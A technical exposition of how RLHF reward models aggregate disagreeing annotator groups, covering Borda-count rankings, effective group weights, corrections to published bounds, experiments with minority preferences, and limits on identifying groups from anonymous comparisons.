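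Two coordinates are enough to represent the cycle of three rankings. In the plane, the comparison score is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle between them. If A, B and C lie 120 degrees apart on a circle of radius 0.89, each score around the cycle is 0.89² × 0.87, or about 0.69, which the logistic function converts to 2/3. An ordinary reward function is the special case in which every response has the vector (1, r), where r is its reward, because the comparison score is then the difference between the two rewards.

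An unrestricted pairwise model needs more data than a single reward function because, for ten responses, it has to learn 45 preferences instead of nine reward gaps. Limited data will leave many of those preferences uncertain. The model will also learn patterns that come from how the developer collected the comparisons, such as the earlier cycle of 100% majorities from two groups that labelled different pairs. A mixture of reward functions with fixed weights can't fit that cycle, but it can fit the accuracy and politeness example exactly and the cycle of three rankings arbitrarily closely.

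Even a pairwise model that matches p* perfectly still incurs the extra loss that comes from not knowing the group. It also doesn't give the reinforcement learning step a single number to maximise. The model can estimate how often a new response would beat a given rival, but the developer has to decide which rivals count. Averaging over a fixed set of rivals gives one score per response, but these scores again cannot show any cycle in the preferences.

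## How a fitted reward model ranks responses when groups disagree

When no reward function can match p* on every pair, the best fit still exactly matches how often each response wins on average. If the developer samples the comparisons evenly enough, those averages also determine how the reward model ranks the responses.

### Average win rates

Fix a prompt, and let w(y, z) be the share of comparisons that set response y against response z. The expected training loss is

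L(r) = −Σ w(y, z)[p*(y ≻ z) ln σ(r(y) − r(z)) + p*(z ≻ y) ln σ(r(z) − r(y))],

summing over all pairs. Changing r(y) affects only the pairs that contain y, and the derivative of the loss with respect to r(y) is the sum over z of w(y, z)[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p*(y ≻ z)]. At the minimum this is zero for every response, so

Σ w(y, z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ w(y, z) p*(y ≻ z).

Dividing both sides by the share of comparisons that involve y gives y's predicted average win rate on the left and its observed average win rate on the right. The model can be wrong about individual pairs, but its errors across any one response's comparisons must cancel out. In the earlier example of accuracy and politeness, response B beat A with probability 0.259 and C with probability 0.741. The fitted model predicts 0.211 and 0.789, so the first is too low by 0.048, the second is too high by the same amount, and B's predicted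 average matches the observed 0.5.

A response that wins all its comparisons would need an infinite reward, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on the squared rewards. With the penalty, predicted win rates no longer exactly equal observed ones, but the result about how responses are ranked still holds.

### The Borda order

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward function ranks responses by Borda count, which is a response's average probability of beating an alternative drawn from the comparison data. The name comes from a voting rule. Their theorem assumes that the reward function can take any values, every pair is equally common, and the data are unlimited. Shirali and colleagues extend it to comparisons in which both responses are drawn independently from the same distribution, whatever that distribution is.

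The proof is short. Let d(z) be the probability of drawing response z. Then w(y, z) is proportional to d(y)d(z), the factor d(y) cancels, and the win-rate condition becomes

Σ d(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ d(z) p*(y ≻ z).

A response compared with itself counts as half a win, which adds the same amount to both sides. The right side is y's Borda count. The left side is an increasing function of r(y), and the function is the same for every response because they all face the same opponents. A response with a higher Borda count therefore has a higher reward.

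The fitted reward model's ranking can contradict the preference of a majority. Suppose that 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, that annotators always choose according to their ranking, and that each pair is compared equally often.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
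| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, but B has the higher average win rate because everyone prefers it to C. The best fit puts B about 0.31 above A, which predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. If the language model starts out equally likely to write A or B and the penalty strength β is 0.1, then after training it is 21 times as likely to write B as A. That outcome is defensible, since B is everyone's first or second choice and 40% of annotators rank A last, but a vote between A and B would choose A.

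Siththaranjan and colleagues also interpret the Borda count as an average percentile. When groups choose without noise, a response's Borda count is the share of sampled responses that a group likes less, averaged over groups. How much a group likes a response affects the count only through the response's place in that group's ranking.

One test of the theorem used simulated data with options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone values an option at its number. From 0.8 upwards, an option is worth twice its number in half of the judgements and nothing in the other half, so its average value still equals its number. But the Borda count drops from about 0.90 just below 0.8 to 0.45 just above it, and the learned rewards closely followed the Borda count.

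If some pairs are compared more often than others, responses face different opponents and the theorem can fail. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves a version for rankings of AI models and notes that the proof requires equal numbers of match-ups. The theorem can fail even in a population with no disagreement. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and −2, and 10% of the comparisons are between A and B and 90% between B and C. B then wins 88% of its comparisons and A only 73%, but the fitted model correctly ranks A first because it accounts for the strength of each response's opponents. A response's raw share of wins is therefore a poor guide to its reward unless the opponents are comparable. Ouyang and colleagues' full rankings pair responses evenly within each prompt.

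### Which responses the annotators compare

Given enough data from a single Bradley–Terry population, a fitted reward model ranks responses in the same order whichever opponents they are compared with, but with a mixture of populations the choice of opponents can change the order. If one response does at least as well as another against every possible opponent, no sampling distribution can reverse their order. If it does better against some opponents and worse against others, the order depends on how often each opponent appears.

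Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with two equally large groups and three responses. Group A gives the responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and group B gives 3, 9 and 4. The aggregate preferences for the first two responses are as follows.

| Response | Against y₁ | Against y₂ | Against y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.575 |
| y₂ | 0.502 | 0.500 | 0.520 |

Response y₂ does better than y₁ by 0.002 when compared against y₁ and y₂, but worse by 0.055 when compared against y₃, mainly because group A nearly always prefers y₃ to y₂. If y₁ and y₂ are equally common, the two differences cancel when y₃ makes up 3.7% of the sampled responses. Raising y₃'s share from 2% to 4% therefore moves y₁ from second place to first, even though no one's preferences have changed. Collecting more data would not prevent this.

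The reversal is tiny, since the two Borda counts differ by about 0.001 before it and 0.0002 after. Another of the paper's examples gives a much larger effect. It has the same two groups and the same first two responses, but the third response is worth 2 to both groups, so it is neither group's favourite. Without the third response, y₂ is barely ahead. When the third is as common as the others, y₁ leads by 0.32, which with β = 0.1 means odds of 24 to 1. Group A ranks y₂ below the third response and group B does not rank y₁ below it, so the comparisons carry information about the groups. But the average reward is 5 for y₂ and 4.5 for y₁, with or without the third response.

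The noise in people's choices can also change how the fitted model ranks responses. In the example with rewards of 6, 1, 4 and 3, 9, 4, the model ranks y₁ first under uniform sampling. If everyone's reward gaps are halved, all the annotators choose less consistently but keep the same individual rankings, and the model ranks y₂ first.

A fitted reward model is most at risk of misranking responses that are rarely compared with each other. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, construct a case in which nearly all comparisons involve one popular response, c. The fit then depends mostly on how the other responses do against c, and is less accurate on the pair a and b. For example, suppose 97% of people give a, b and c rewards of 1, 0 and 5, and 3% give them 0, 5 and 0. In direct comparisons, a beats b 71% of the time. But a beats c only 3.2% of the time, while b beats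 c 3.6% of the time because the small group strongly prefers b. If c makes up 99% of the sampled responses, the fitted model gives b a higher reward than a.

This would be harmless if the language model learned to write c. But in Gölz and colleagues' construction, the model almost never wrote c before reinforcement learning, and the penalty for drifting from its starting point stops it from learning to, so it writes b rather than a. Such a mismatch between the compared responses and the model's own is less likely when annotators compare responses from the model that reinforcement learning starts from, as is standard, than when a developer reuses comparisons of other models' responses.

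### A test on survey questions

Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys to test how often sampling could affect rankings based on real opinions. They grouped respondents by party leaning and estimated each group's reward for each answer from how often the group chose it. They then calculated pairwise preferences from these rewards and looked for the smallest departure from uniform sampling that would change the Borda ranking.

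The ranking could change in 306 questions, about 20%, and the top answer could change in 136 of them. In half of the 306, a shift of less than 0.23 in total variation was enough. Total variation is the amount of probability that has to move. For example, if four answers are sampled equally often, moving 0.23 from one to another would leave the first with 0.02 and the second with 0.48. Shirali and colleagues call such a shift "modest", which understates it a little, although responses from a language model are rarely anywhere near equally common.

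One of the questions asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Under uniform sampling, the third answer ranks first, although each group ranks it second or third. A shift of 0.2 changes which answer ranks first.

The count of 306 could be misleadingly high or low. It includes reversals by margins as small as 0.00001, which would hardly affect a trained model. But three political groups are a coarse division, and finer groups might disagree more. The respondents also picked one answer from a list instead of comparing pairs, so the pairwise preferences depend on the model used to estimate them. For most questions, the Borda ranking agreed with the ranking by average reward. Shirali and colleagues suggest this is because the groups often gave similar answers.

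### A middling response can win

Borda counts can also favour a compromise that few people strongly want. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, three groups of equal size judge short, medium and long summaries.

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

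The medium summary has the lowest average reward and the highest Borda count. Two of the three groups prefer it to the short one, and a different pair prefers it to the long one. The large rewards that the first two groups give to their favourites add little to those summaries' Borda counts, because a group that already chooses its favourite in nearly every comparison can't choose it much more often.

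With these numbers, the medium summary beats each of the others only 50.3% of the time, and raising the value of the favourites from 4 to 4.3 would put it last. The effect is more robust if everyone values a medium summary at 2 and the favourites are worth 7. Medium then wins 59% of the time, and with β = 0.1 the trained model is 37 times as likely to write a medium summary as a long one. The medium summary still has the lowest average reward, at 2 compared with 2.33 for the others.

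Averaging the groups' preferences into p* largely removes the strength of the first two groups' feelings, before anyone fits a reward model. Misfit does not cause this result, because the short and long summaries tie and medium beats both by the same margin, so a single reward function reproduces all three aggregate preferences exactly. The choice of summaries to compare does not matter either.

### Effective weights

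Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe the same loss in terms of the groups' reward functions. They assume that every group's reward is a weighted sum of the same features of a response, such as accuracy and politeness. Group u's reward vector, θ_u, lists its weights, and X is the difference in features between two responses. The group's reward gap is then X·θ_u, the sum of each feature difference times its weight.

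For a fitted vector θ̂, the derivative of the loss is zero when

E[σ(X·θ̂) X] = Σ η(u) E[σ(X·θ_u) X].

If X follows a normal distribution with mean zero, a result called Stein's lemma says that E[σ(X·θ) X] equals the covariance matrix of X times θ times E[σ′(X·θ)], where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. The covariance matrix appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

θ̂ ∝ Σ η(u) v(u) θ_u, where v(u) = E[σ′(X·θ_u)].

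The fitted reward vector therefore points in the same direction as a weighted mean of the groups' reward vectors, where group u's effective weight is η(u)v(u) divided by the sum of that product over all groups. Because σ′ = σ(1 − σ), v(u) is the average variance of the group's choices. This variance is largest, at 0.25, for a group that always splits evenly and is close to zero for a group that nearly always agrees, so groups with firm preferences count for less than their share of the comparisons.

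Suppose one group supplies 80% of the comparisons and cares mildly about accuracy, with a reward vector of (1, 0). The other group supplies 20% and cares only about politeness, with a reward vector of (0, k). The two features are uncorrelated, and each has variance 1. The last two columns of the table give the weight on politeness divided by the weight on accuracy.

| k | Share η of second group | Effective weight | Ratio in average reward | Ratio in fitted reward |
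|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 2.50 | 0.48 |

At k = 4, the average reward weights accuracy and politeness equally, while the fitted reward weights politeness less than half as much as accuracy.

Firmer preferences never reduce the group's influence on the fitted reward here, but that influence levels off. The group's effective weight tends to zero, while the vector it multiplies grows at the same rate, so the product settles at a fixed length of about 0.40 when the features have variance 1. In the table, the ratio in the fitted reward keeps rising with k and levels off at 0.48. Aouad and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that, in the limit, the people who care most have no influence on the fit. The mixture itself has a corresponding cap, since no group can move p*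 by more than its feedback weight.

A long reward vector may also reflect very consistent choices rather than strong feeling, since both produce the same data under the Bradley–Terry model. If the second group in the table is merely more careful, a ratio of 0.44 may be fairer than 1.00.

The weighting can make the fitted model reward a feature that the average preference ignores. In Aouad and colleagues' example, two groups of equal size have preference vectors (2, −1) and (0, 1). Their average is (1, 0), so the second feature should not matter. But the groups' effective weights are 0.41 and 0.59, so the fitted vector points along (0.81, 0.19) and rewards the second feature.

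They also measured the effect with 200 simulated people, whose preferences a language model generated from real survey answers. The vector from the standard fit was 63 degrees away from the average reward vector, but the two ranked only about 12% of the pairs differently. Some of that angle is ordinary estimation error, since each vector had 2,880 entries.

### What a higher reward means

Under the conditions of the Borda theorem, a reward model that scores y above z shows that y would win more often than z against responses sampled like those in the training data. The score is often taken to show that people prefer y to z, but a majority may still prefer z in a direct comparison, as with A and B in the 60–40 example, and z may have the higher average reward, as with the summaries. Anonymous comparisons cannot in general determine which response has the higher average reward, however well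 the model fits them. Shirali and colleagues advise against using trained models to represent a population's aggregate preferences and regard them as tools for making decisions.

Developers can find out what a majority thinks of two responses by looking at direct comparisons of those two. They can also refit the reward model with some kinds of response given more or less weight. If the model's ranking changes, it depended partly on which responses the annotators happened to see.

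### Reward models that generalise across prompts

The claims so far about individual responses assume that training can adjust each reward separately, but real reward models compute rewards from features that many responses share. Halpern and colleagues say that shared features and sparse data together obscure the underlying Borda rule. Gölz and colleagues set the problem aside by analysing one prompt at a time.

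A weaker version of the win-rate condition still holds, but it covers only averages over responses that share a feature and no longer covers any single response. A reward model's last layer usually computes a weighted sum of features, and at a minimum of the loss the derivative with respect to each weight is zero. Suppose one feature records whether a response contains a list. Then, among all comparisons in which exactly one response has a list, the model predicts the right overall share of wins for the response with the list. It may still overrate lists in answers about poetry and underrate them in answers about cooking.

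The Borda theorem is weaker when the reward model has to generalise across prompts. In HH-RLHF, the Borda count for a single prompt is one person's choice, so the ranking must come largely from other prompts. The ranking still depends on sampling, which now includes the developer's choice of prompts. Aouad and colleagues' result handles generalisation better because it assumes shared features, but it requires those features to be normally distributed and every group's reward to be linear in them. Without these assumptions, the exact formula for the effective weights no longer holds.

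Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF, which combines data judged by two standards, helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, the model trained on the harmlessness half for 3.7%, and the model trained on both for 25.1%. The researchers attribute the last figure to Borda aggregation of the two standards. The experiment confirms that the pooled model compromises between the standards, but it can't show that the model follows the Borda rule, because almost any way of blending them would give a figure between the other two.

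## How far the aggregate lies from each group's preferences

A pooled reward model lies between the preferences of the groups that trained it, usually closer to some than to others. If it matches p* exactly, its distance from each group depends only on the groups' preferences and feedback weights.

### The distance on one comparison

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in the probabilities they give to each outcome. A comparison has two outcomes, and if p_u and p* differ by some amount on y₁ winning, they differ by the same amount on y₂ winning. The distance is therefore

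TV(p_u, p*) = ½(|p_u − p*| + |(1 − p_u) − (1 − p*)|) = |p_u − p*|.

With two groups, p* = η(A) p_A + (1 − η(A)) p_B. Subtracting this from p_A gives

p_A − p* = (1 − η(A))(p_A − p_B).

With two groups, each group's distance from the aggregate is the distance between the groups multiplied by the other group's weight. In the earlier example, A has weight 0.8 and prefers y₁ with probability 0.9, while B has weight 0.2 and prefers y₁ with probability 0.1. The groups are 0.8 apart and the aggregate is 0.74. A is therefore 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 from the aggregate, and B is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 from it.

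Averaged over comparisons, the distance is 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.256. With equal weights it would be 0.4. Uneven weights reduce the average distance but put the smaller group much further from the aggregate than the larger one.

With more than two groups, the formula still holds if p_B is the weighted average of the other groups' preferences. A small group can then be close to the aggregate. If three groups with weights 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45 prefer y₁ with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the aggregate is 0.5, which equals the smallest group's preference and is 0.4 from each large group's. The largest group can also be the furthest away. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and preferences of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, the aggregate is 0.45, which is 0.45 from the largest group's preference and 0.35 and 0.25 from the others.

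### A lower bound on the reward mismatch

Chakraborty and colleagues use total variation to limit how well one reward model can fit each group. They assume that a reward is a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = φ·ψ(x, y), where the feature vector ψ has length at most D. The vector φ* reproduces the aggregate preference, and φ_u reproduces the preferences of group u. Their Lemma 1 is

‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η(u))/(4D).

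For another group j, ε is the distance from j to u minus the distance from j to the furthest group other than u. The paper calls the distance between two groups their diversity, so ε measures how much more u differs from j than any other group does.

The proof first shows that TV(p_u, p*) is at least ε(1 − η(u)), because j's distance from an average of groups cannot exceed its average distance from those groups. It then shows that changing φ by some amount changes a predicted probability by at most 4D times that amount, so preferences that are far apart need parameters that are far apart.

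The constant 4D is eight times as large as necessary. The slope of σ is σ(1 − σ), which is at most ¼, and the features of two responses differ by a vector of length at most 2D, so a probability can change by at most D/2 times the change in φ. The paper's 4D comes from replacing σ − σ² with σ + σ², which can be as large as 2. The corrected bound is 2ε(1 − η(u))/D.

If a single feature equals 1 for y₁ and −1 for y₂, then D = 1. In the example, φ is then 1.10 for group A, −1.10 for group B and 0.52 for the aggregate.

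| Group | Actual mismatch | Bound with 4D | Bound with D/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| B | 1.62 | 0.16 | 1.28 |

With two groups, ε is the distance between them, and the lemma works well once the constant is corrected. With three or more, the lemma can fail to cover the groups it is meant to describe, for example when the dissenting 20% consists of two groups of 10% that nearly agree.

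| Group | Weight | Preference for y₁ | Distance from p* | Lower bound, ε(1 − η(u)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.158 | 0.156 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.642 | 0.018 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.622 | None |

Group B is only 0.02 further from A than C is, so ε is 0.02. Group C is not the furthest from any other group, so its ε is negative and the lemma gives no bound for it. If B and C agreed exactly, neither would get a bound. The proof's "minority" group is chosen by distance from the others, regardless of size, so here the minority is A, which supplies 80% of the comparisons. The formula that uses the average of all the other groups avoids the problem because it gives every group's distance exactly, without ε.

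The lemma also assumes that a single reward function can represent p*, which is usually not possible when there are three or more responses. In the earlier example of accuracy and politeness, both groups preferred response A to response C with probability 0.982, but the best single reward function predicted 0.934. The fitted model was 0.048 away from both groups even though they agreed. On A against B, the misfit reduced the model's distance from the group that cared about accuracy from 0.241 to 0.193, which is below the proof's lower bound. A version of the lemma that allows for misfit has to subtract the distance between p* and the model's prediction from that bound.

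### From the reward model to the trained model

Theorem 1 extends the argument to reinforcement learning. Let π_u be the language model that step three would produce with group u's own reward function, and π the one it produces with the pooled reward. The alignment gap is how much worse π does than π_u on the step-three objective, when u's rewards are used to score both. The theorem gives the bound

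gap ≥ λ ε(1 − η(u)) / (64 β² L D²).

λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, and it is small if responses hardly vary along some combination of features. L is 1/c, where c is a lower bound on the probability the models assign to any response.

The lower bound on the gap is missing a square in its numerator. In Appendix E, the gap is at least a constant times ‖φ* − φ_u‖², and the proof then substitutes the bound from Lemma 1. It squares the denominator, 4D, to get 16D², but leaves the numerator as ε(1 − η(u)) when it should be ε²(1 − η(u))². Since ε and 1 − η(u) are both at most 1, the published bound is larger than the proof supports.

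The theorem's lower bound on the gap is also false in some cases. One counterexample has two equally large groups that prefer y₁ with probabilities 0.501 and 0.499, the same single feature as before, β = 1, and a starting model that writes each response half the time. The pooled reward is flat, so π still writes each response half the time. The actual gap is about 0.000002 for each group, but the theorem's bound is 0.000016. With the square, the bound falls to about 0.00000002.

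Other steps in the appendix need correcting. The proof there omits the normalising term that makes a model's probabilities add up to 1, so adding the same amount to every response's reward would count as a mismatch even though it leaves the trained model unchanged. L should also be squared, and the curvature of the objective should be β instead of 1.

None of these approximations is necessary, because the gap has an exact formula. The model that is best for group u satisfies r_u = β ln(π_u/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. Substituting this into the step-three objective leaves

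gap = β KL(π ‖ π_u).

For the example with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and a neutral starting model, the results are as follows.

| β | Probability that π writes y₁ | A's gap | B's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 1.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.99997 | 0.00003 | 2.20 |

With β = 1, B's gap is eleven times A's. With β = 0.1, A loses almost nothing, while B loses the whole difference in value between its preferred response and the other one. Liu and colleagues describe a related result, "preference collapse", in which RLHF without suitable regularisation can favour the highest-reward response more than expected, even when the reward model has captured people's preferences.

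### The meaning of "impossibility"

Chakraborty and colleagues call Theorem 1 an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. With the square restored, and when its assumptions hold, the theorem shows that the trained model is not the best possible one for a group whose preferences stand out. Any single model that treats everyone alike has the same limitation, whatever the training method, because no model can have a gap of zero for two groups with different ideal models. This includes a model trained with the paper's own remedy, which maximises the reward of the worst-off group.

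A group can have a positive gap and still get the responses it prefers. If two equal groups prefer y₁ with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7, the aggregate is 0.8, and the theorem gives both groups a positive gap. Yet both want y₁, and with a weak penalty both nearly always get it. The gap is also positive when the model writes what one group rejects, so the practical question is how large the gaps are. The bound is a poor guide to their size. For group B with β = 1, it is about 0.002 as published, while the actual gap is 1.16.

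### Experiments with simulated groups

The paper's experiments date from 2024 and use models far smaller than current ones. In the film-review test, 80% of the preferences favoured positive texts and 20% favoured short ones. The researchers trained GPT-2 with the three standard steps of RLHF, and the resulting model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

Both groups chose the more positive text when it was also the shorter one. If sentiment and length are unrelated, this happens in half the pairs, and the minority's average distance from p* over all pairs is 0.4, compared with 0.8 on the pairs where the groups disagree. The groups' preferences were also compatible, since the max-min model in the same paper generated reviews that were both positive and short.

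The result is more extreme than the mixture alone would predict. If the two qualities are independent and normally distributed, the effective-weights formula makes the fitted reward for brevity a quarter of the reward for positive sentiment. A model whose reviews were already as positive as it could make them would then still gain reward by shortening them. Something else probably contributed, such as a reward model that learned length poorly or a tendency for longer reviews to sound more positive.

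The other experiment varied the weights directly, using GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. One group wanted answers a primary school pupil could follow, and the other wanted answers only a doctoral student in the field could understand. The researchers trained a single reward model based on Tulu2-7B while changing the ratio of users in the two groups. The last column of the table below weights the accuracies for the two groups by that ratio.

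| Ratio | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Plain mean | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

Most of the minority's loss in accuracy occurs as the ratio of majority to minority goes from 1:1 to 2:1. Total variation would rise more steadily, because the minority's distance from p* is proportional to the majority's weight, which goes from 0.50 to 0.67, 0.86 and 0.91. But accuracy depends only on which response has the higher reward, and this switches as soon as p* crosses one half. By 10:1, the reward model is less accurate for the minority than random guessing.

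The paper reports the unweighted mean as the total, which falls by 12 points. A developer who tested the reward model on held-out data with the same mix as the training data would instead see the weighted mean, which is 0.69 at both 1:1 and 10:1. The developer therefore could not detect the minority's loss from overall accuracy.

The loss carried over to the language model during reinforcement learning. The researchers ran this step for three pairs of opposed groups and had GPT-4 compare the trained models' answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B. As the majority-to-minority ratio rose from 1:1 to 10:1, the win rate by the minority's standard fell from 52–54% to 45–46%, while the majority's changed by less than one point. With 50 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 7 points, so no single drop is convincing, but the win rate fell by 7 or 8 points for all three minorities,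 which is better evidence.

Later simulations give mixed support. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, reran the film-review test with minority shares from 1% to 20% and found that the minority's score fell as its share shrank, even under max-min training. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, report an accuracy of 56% for one group and 40–41% for two others, and attribute the difference to majority dominance. Their result is poor evidence about weights, because they simulated 20 raters in each group, so no group outnumbered the others, and the pooled model's overall accuracy was only 47%.

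Shen and colleagues tested this on a 3-billion-parameter reward model, although their groups are criteria of judgement, not people. When they trained the model on pooled comparisons covering nine criteria, it was right 88% of the time on humour and 33% on scientific rigour. The same design reached 93% on scientific rigour when trained on a large general-purpose dataset, so the low score came from the pooled comparisons, not from the model's inability to reward rigour.

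### Outvoted once or every time

In the ratio experiment, GPT-4 was told to apply the same opposed standards to every prompt, but a real annotator may be in the minority on one question and in the majority on the next. The distance on a single comparison does not show whether an annotator is in the minority or the majority.

Suppose a population splits 80 to 20 on each of ten questions, and each person always answers a given question the same way. In one version, the same 20% dissent on all ten questions. They are 0.8 from the aggregate on each question, and everyone else is 0.2 away. In another version, five equal blocks each dissent on a different pair of questions. Each person's average distance from the aggregate is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

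The anonymous comparisons, p*, the reward model and the trained language model are the same in both versions. If the penalty in step three is weak, the language model gives the majority's answer to every question. In the first version, a fifth of the population then never gets the answer they prefer, while in the second everyone gets it on eight questions out of ten.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that users who are in the minority on formality, detail and communication style at once get a model that suits them in none of these respects. The number of such users depends on how the traits are related. If 30% of people are in the minority on each trait and the traits are independent, 66% are in the minority on at least one but fewer than 3% on all three. If the traits always go together, the same 30% are in the minority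 on all three.

### Evidence from human annotators

One way to look for persistent minorities is to measure how often each person agrees with the majority vote. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, did this for the five busiest annotators in OpenAI's summarisation data. The five disagreed on 49% of the pairs, but each agreed with the majority 81–87% of the time. Each person's own vote counts towards the majority, so if all five had answered at random, each would have agreed with it 69% of the time. All five were well above that, and none was a consistent dissenter. Reward models fitted to individuals did about as well on this data as the pooled model.

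The same researchers also used a simulated dataset in which eight existing reward models stood in for users. One simulated user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A reward model based on LLaMA-2-7B and trained on pooled data did not capture this user's preferences, but a model trained only on that user's data did. The pattern from the ratio experiment therefore appears when someone disagrees with the rest on most questions, but a sample of five workers from one summarisation project can't show how common such people are.

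In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) trained a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B on pooled comparisons from PRISM. It correctly predicted 64% of the choices of participants it had not seen. For each of 1,394 participants, Raj then estimated how much their scores for responses rose or fell as the model's reward increased. The slope was negative for only one person, so almost nobody's preferences ran opposite to the pooled reward overall. However, the method pulls each slope towards the average, which hides some opposition among people who gave few scores. A person can also have a positive slope because they share others' dislike of bad answers, even if their preferences on religion or politics are always in the minority.

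In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) measure a pooled model's effect on each person across many questions. They assume that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same features, that training and use involve the same mix of questions, and that the model chooses between two responses with the probabilities its reward function predicts. Under these assumptions, they prove that the pooled model serves each person exactly as well, on average, as a procedure that picks a random annotator for each question and follows that annotator's choice. The proof doesn't require p* to be representable, because the fitted model's errors cancel out across each feature, as they did for average win rates.

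In the random-annotator procedure, a person's benefit on one question, compared with a coin flip between the two responses, is their reward gap in favour of y₁ multiplied by p* − ½, where p* is the aggregate preference for y₁. In the example with an aggregate of 0.74, group A gains 2.2 × 0.24 ≈ 0.53 and group B loses the same amount. Gains and losses add up over questions, and each depends on both the size of the majority and the size of the person's reward gap. Someone outvoted 95 to 5 on a question where their reward gap is 1 loses 0.45. If they are in the majority of a 55 to 45 split on another question, where their gap is 2, they gain only 0.10, so over the two questions they do worse than with a coin flip.

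Wojtowicz and colleagues applied this to 2,387 annotators from Community Alignment, describing responses by 15 features and fitting a set of weights to each person's choices. Some annotators were worse off than with a coin flip. When the researchers required the model to keep everyone above a minimum, most of the loss to others came from protecting a small number of people. This is the most direct evidence that a pooled model can fail particular people across a range of questions. But the calculation relies on estimated preferences, so some annotators may appear worse off only because of estimation error. The main results also assume that people choose almost deterministically, and the differences between annotators were smaller when their choices were noisier. The researchers did not train a language model on the pooled comparisons and ask the same people to judge it.

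Disagreement was milder in the same study's data on kidney allocation and food donations. People mostly disagreed about how much each consideration should count, and seldom about whether it should count for or against an option. In Community Alignment and in data on whom a self-driving car should save, people disagreed about both.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and found that models fine-tuned on different groups' preferences behaved differently. This supports the idea that the groups' ideal models differ, but it does not show that any group is persistently outvoted.

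None of these studies repeats the ratio experiment with human annotators. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that majority voting suppressed minority judgements in a hate-speech dataset, but it presents the extension to RLHF reward models as an untested hypothesis. Its dataset has three annotators per post, so a two-to-one split could reflect a minority view or one person's misreading.

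## Recovering the groups and their weights from feedback

Developers can measure how badly a pooled model serves a group only if they know what the group prefers, but most preference datasets do not record group membership. Developers would therefore have to infer the groups and their weights from the comparisons. The groups and weights are identifiable if unlimited data of the kind available would determine them uniquely. Unlimited anonymous feedback reveals only the aggregate preference p* for every pair, so it identifies them only if exactly one mixture could have produced p*.

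### Different populations, same comparisons

Suppose half of the annotators rank three responses ABC, the other half rank them CBA, and nobody makes mistakes. Every response then wins exactly half of its comparisons with every other. The same happens if half rank them BAC and half CAB. B is everyone's second choice in the first population, but in the second it is the favourite of one half and the last choice of the other. A developer cannot tell from anonymous comparisons which population gave them.

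The number of groups and their weights can be just as uncertain. Kim and colleagues give an example with two populations. In the first, three equal groups rank the responses ABC, BAC and CAB. In the second, two thirds of people rank them ABC and one third CBA. In both populations, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C with probability 2/3 each, but B is the favourite of a third of the people in the first and of nobody in the second.

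Comparing more responses makes the problem worse if any mixture of rankings is allowed. Three responses can be ranked in six ways. The shares of these rankings sum to one, so five are unknown, but there are only three pairwise probabilities from which to determine them. With four responses, there are 23 unknown shares and six pairwise probabilities.

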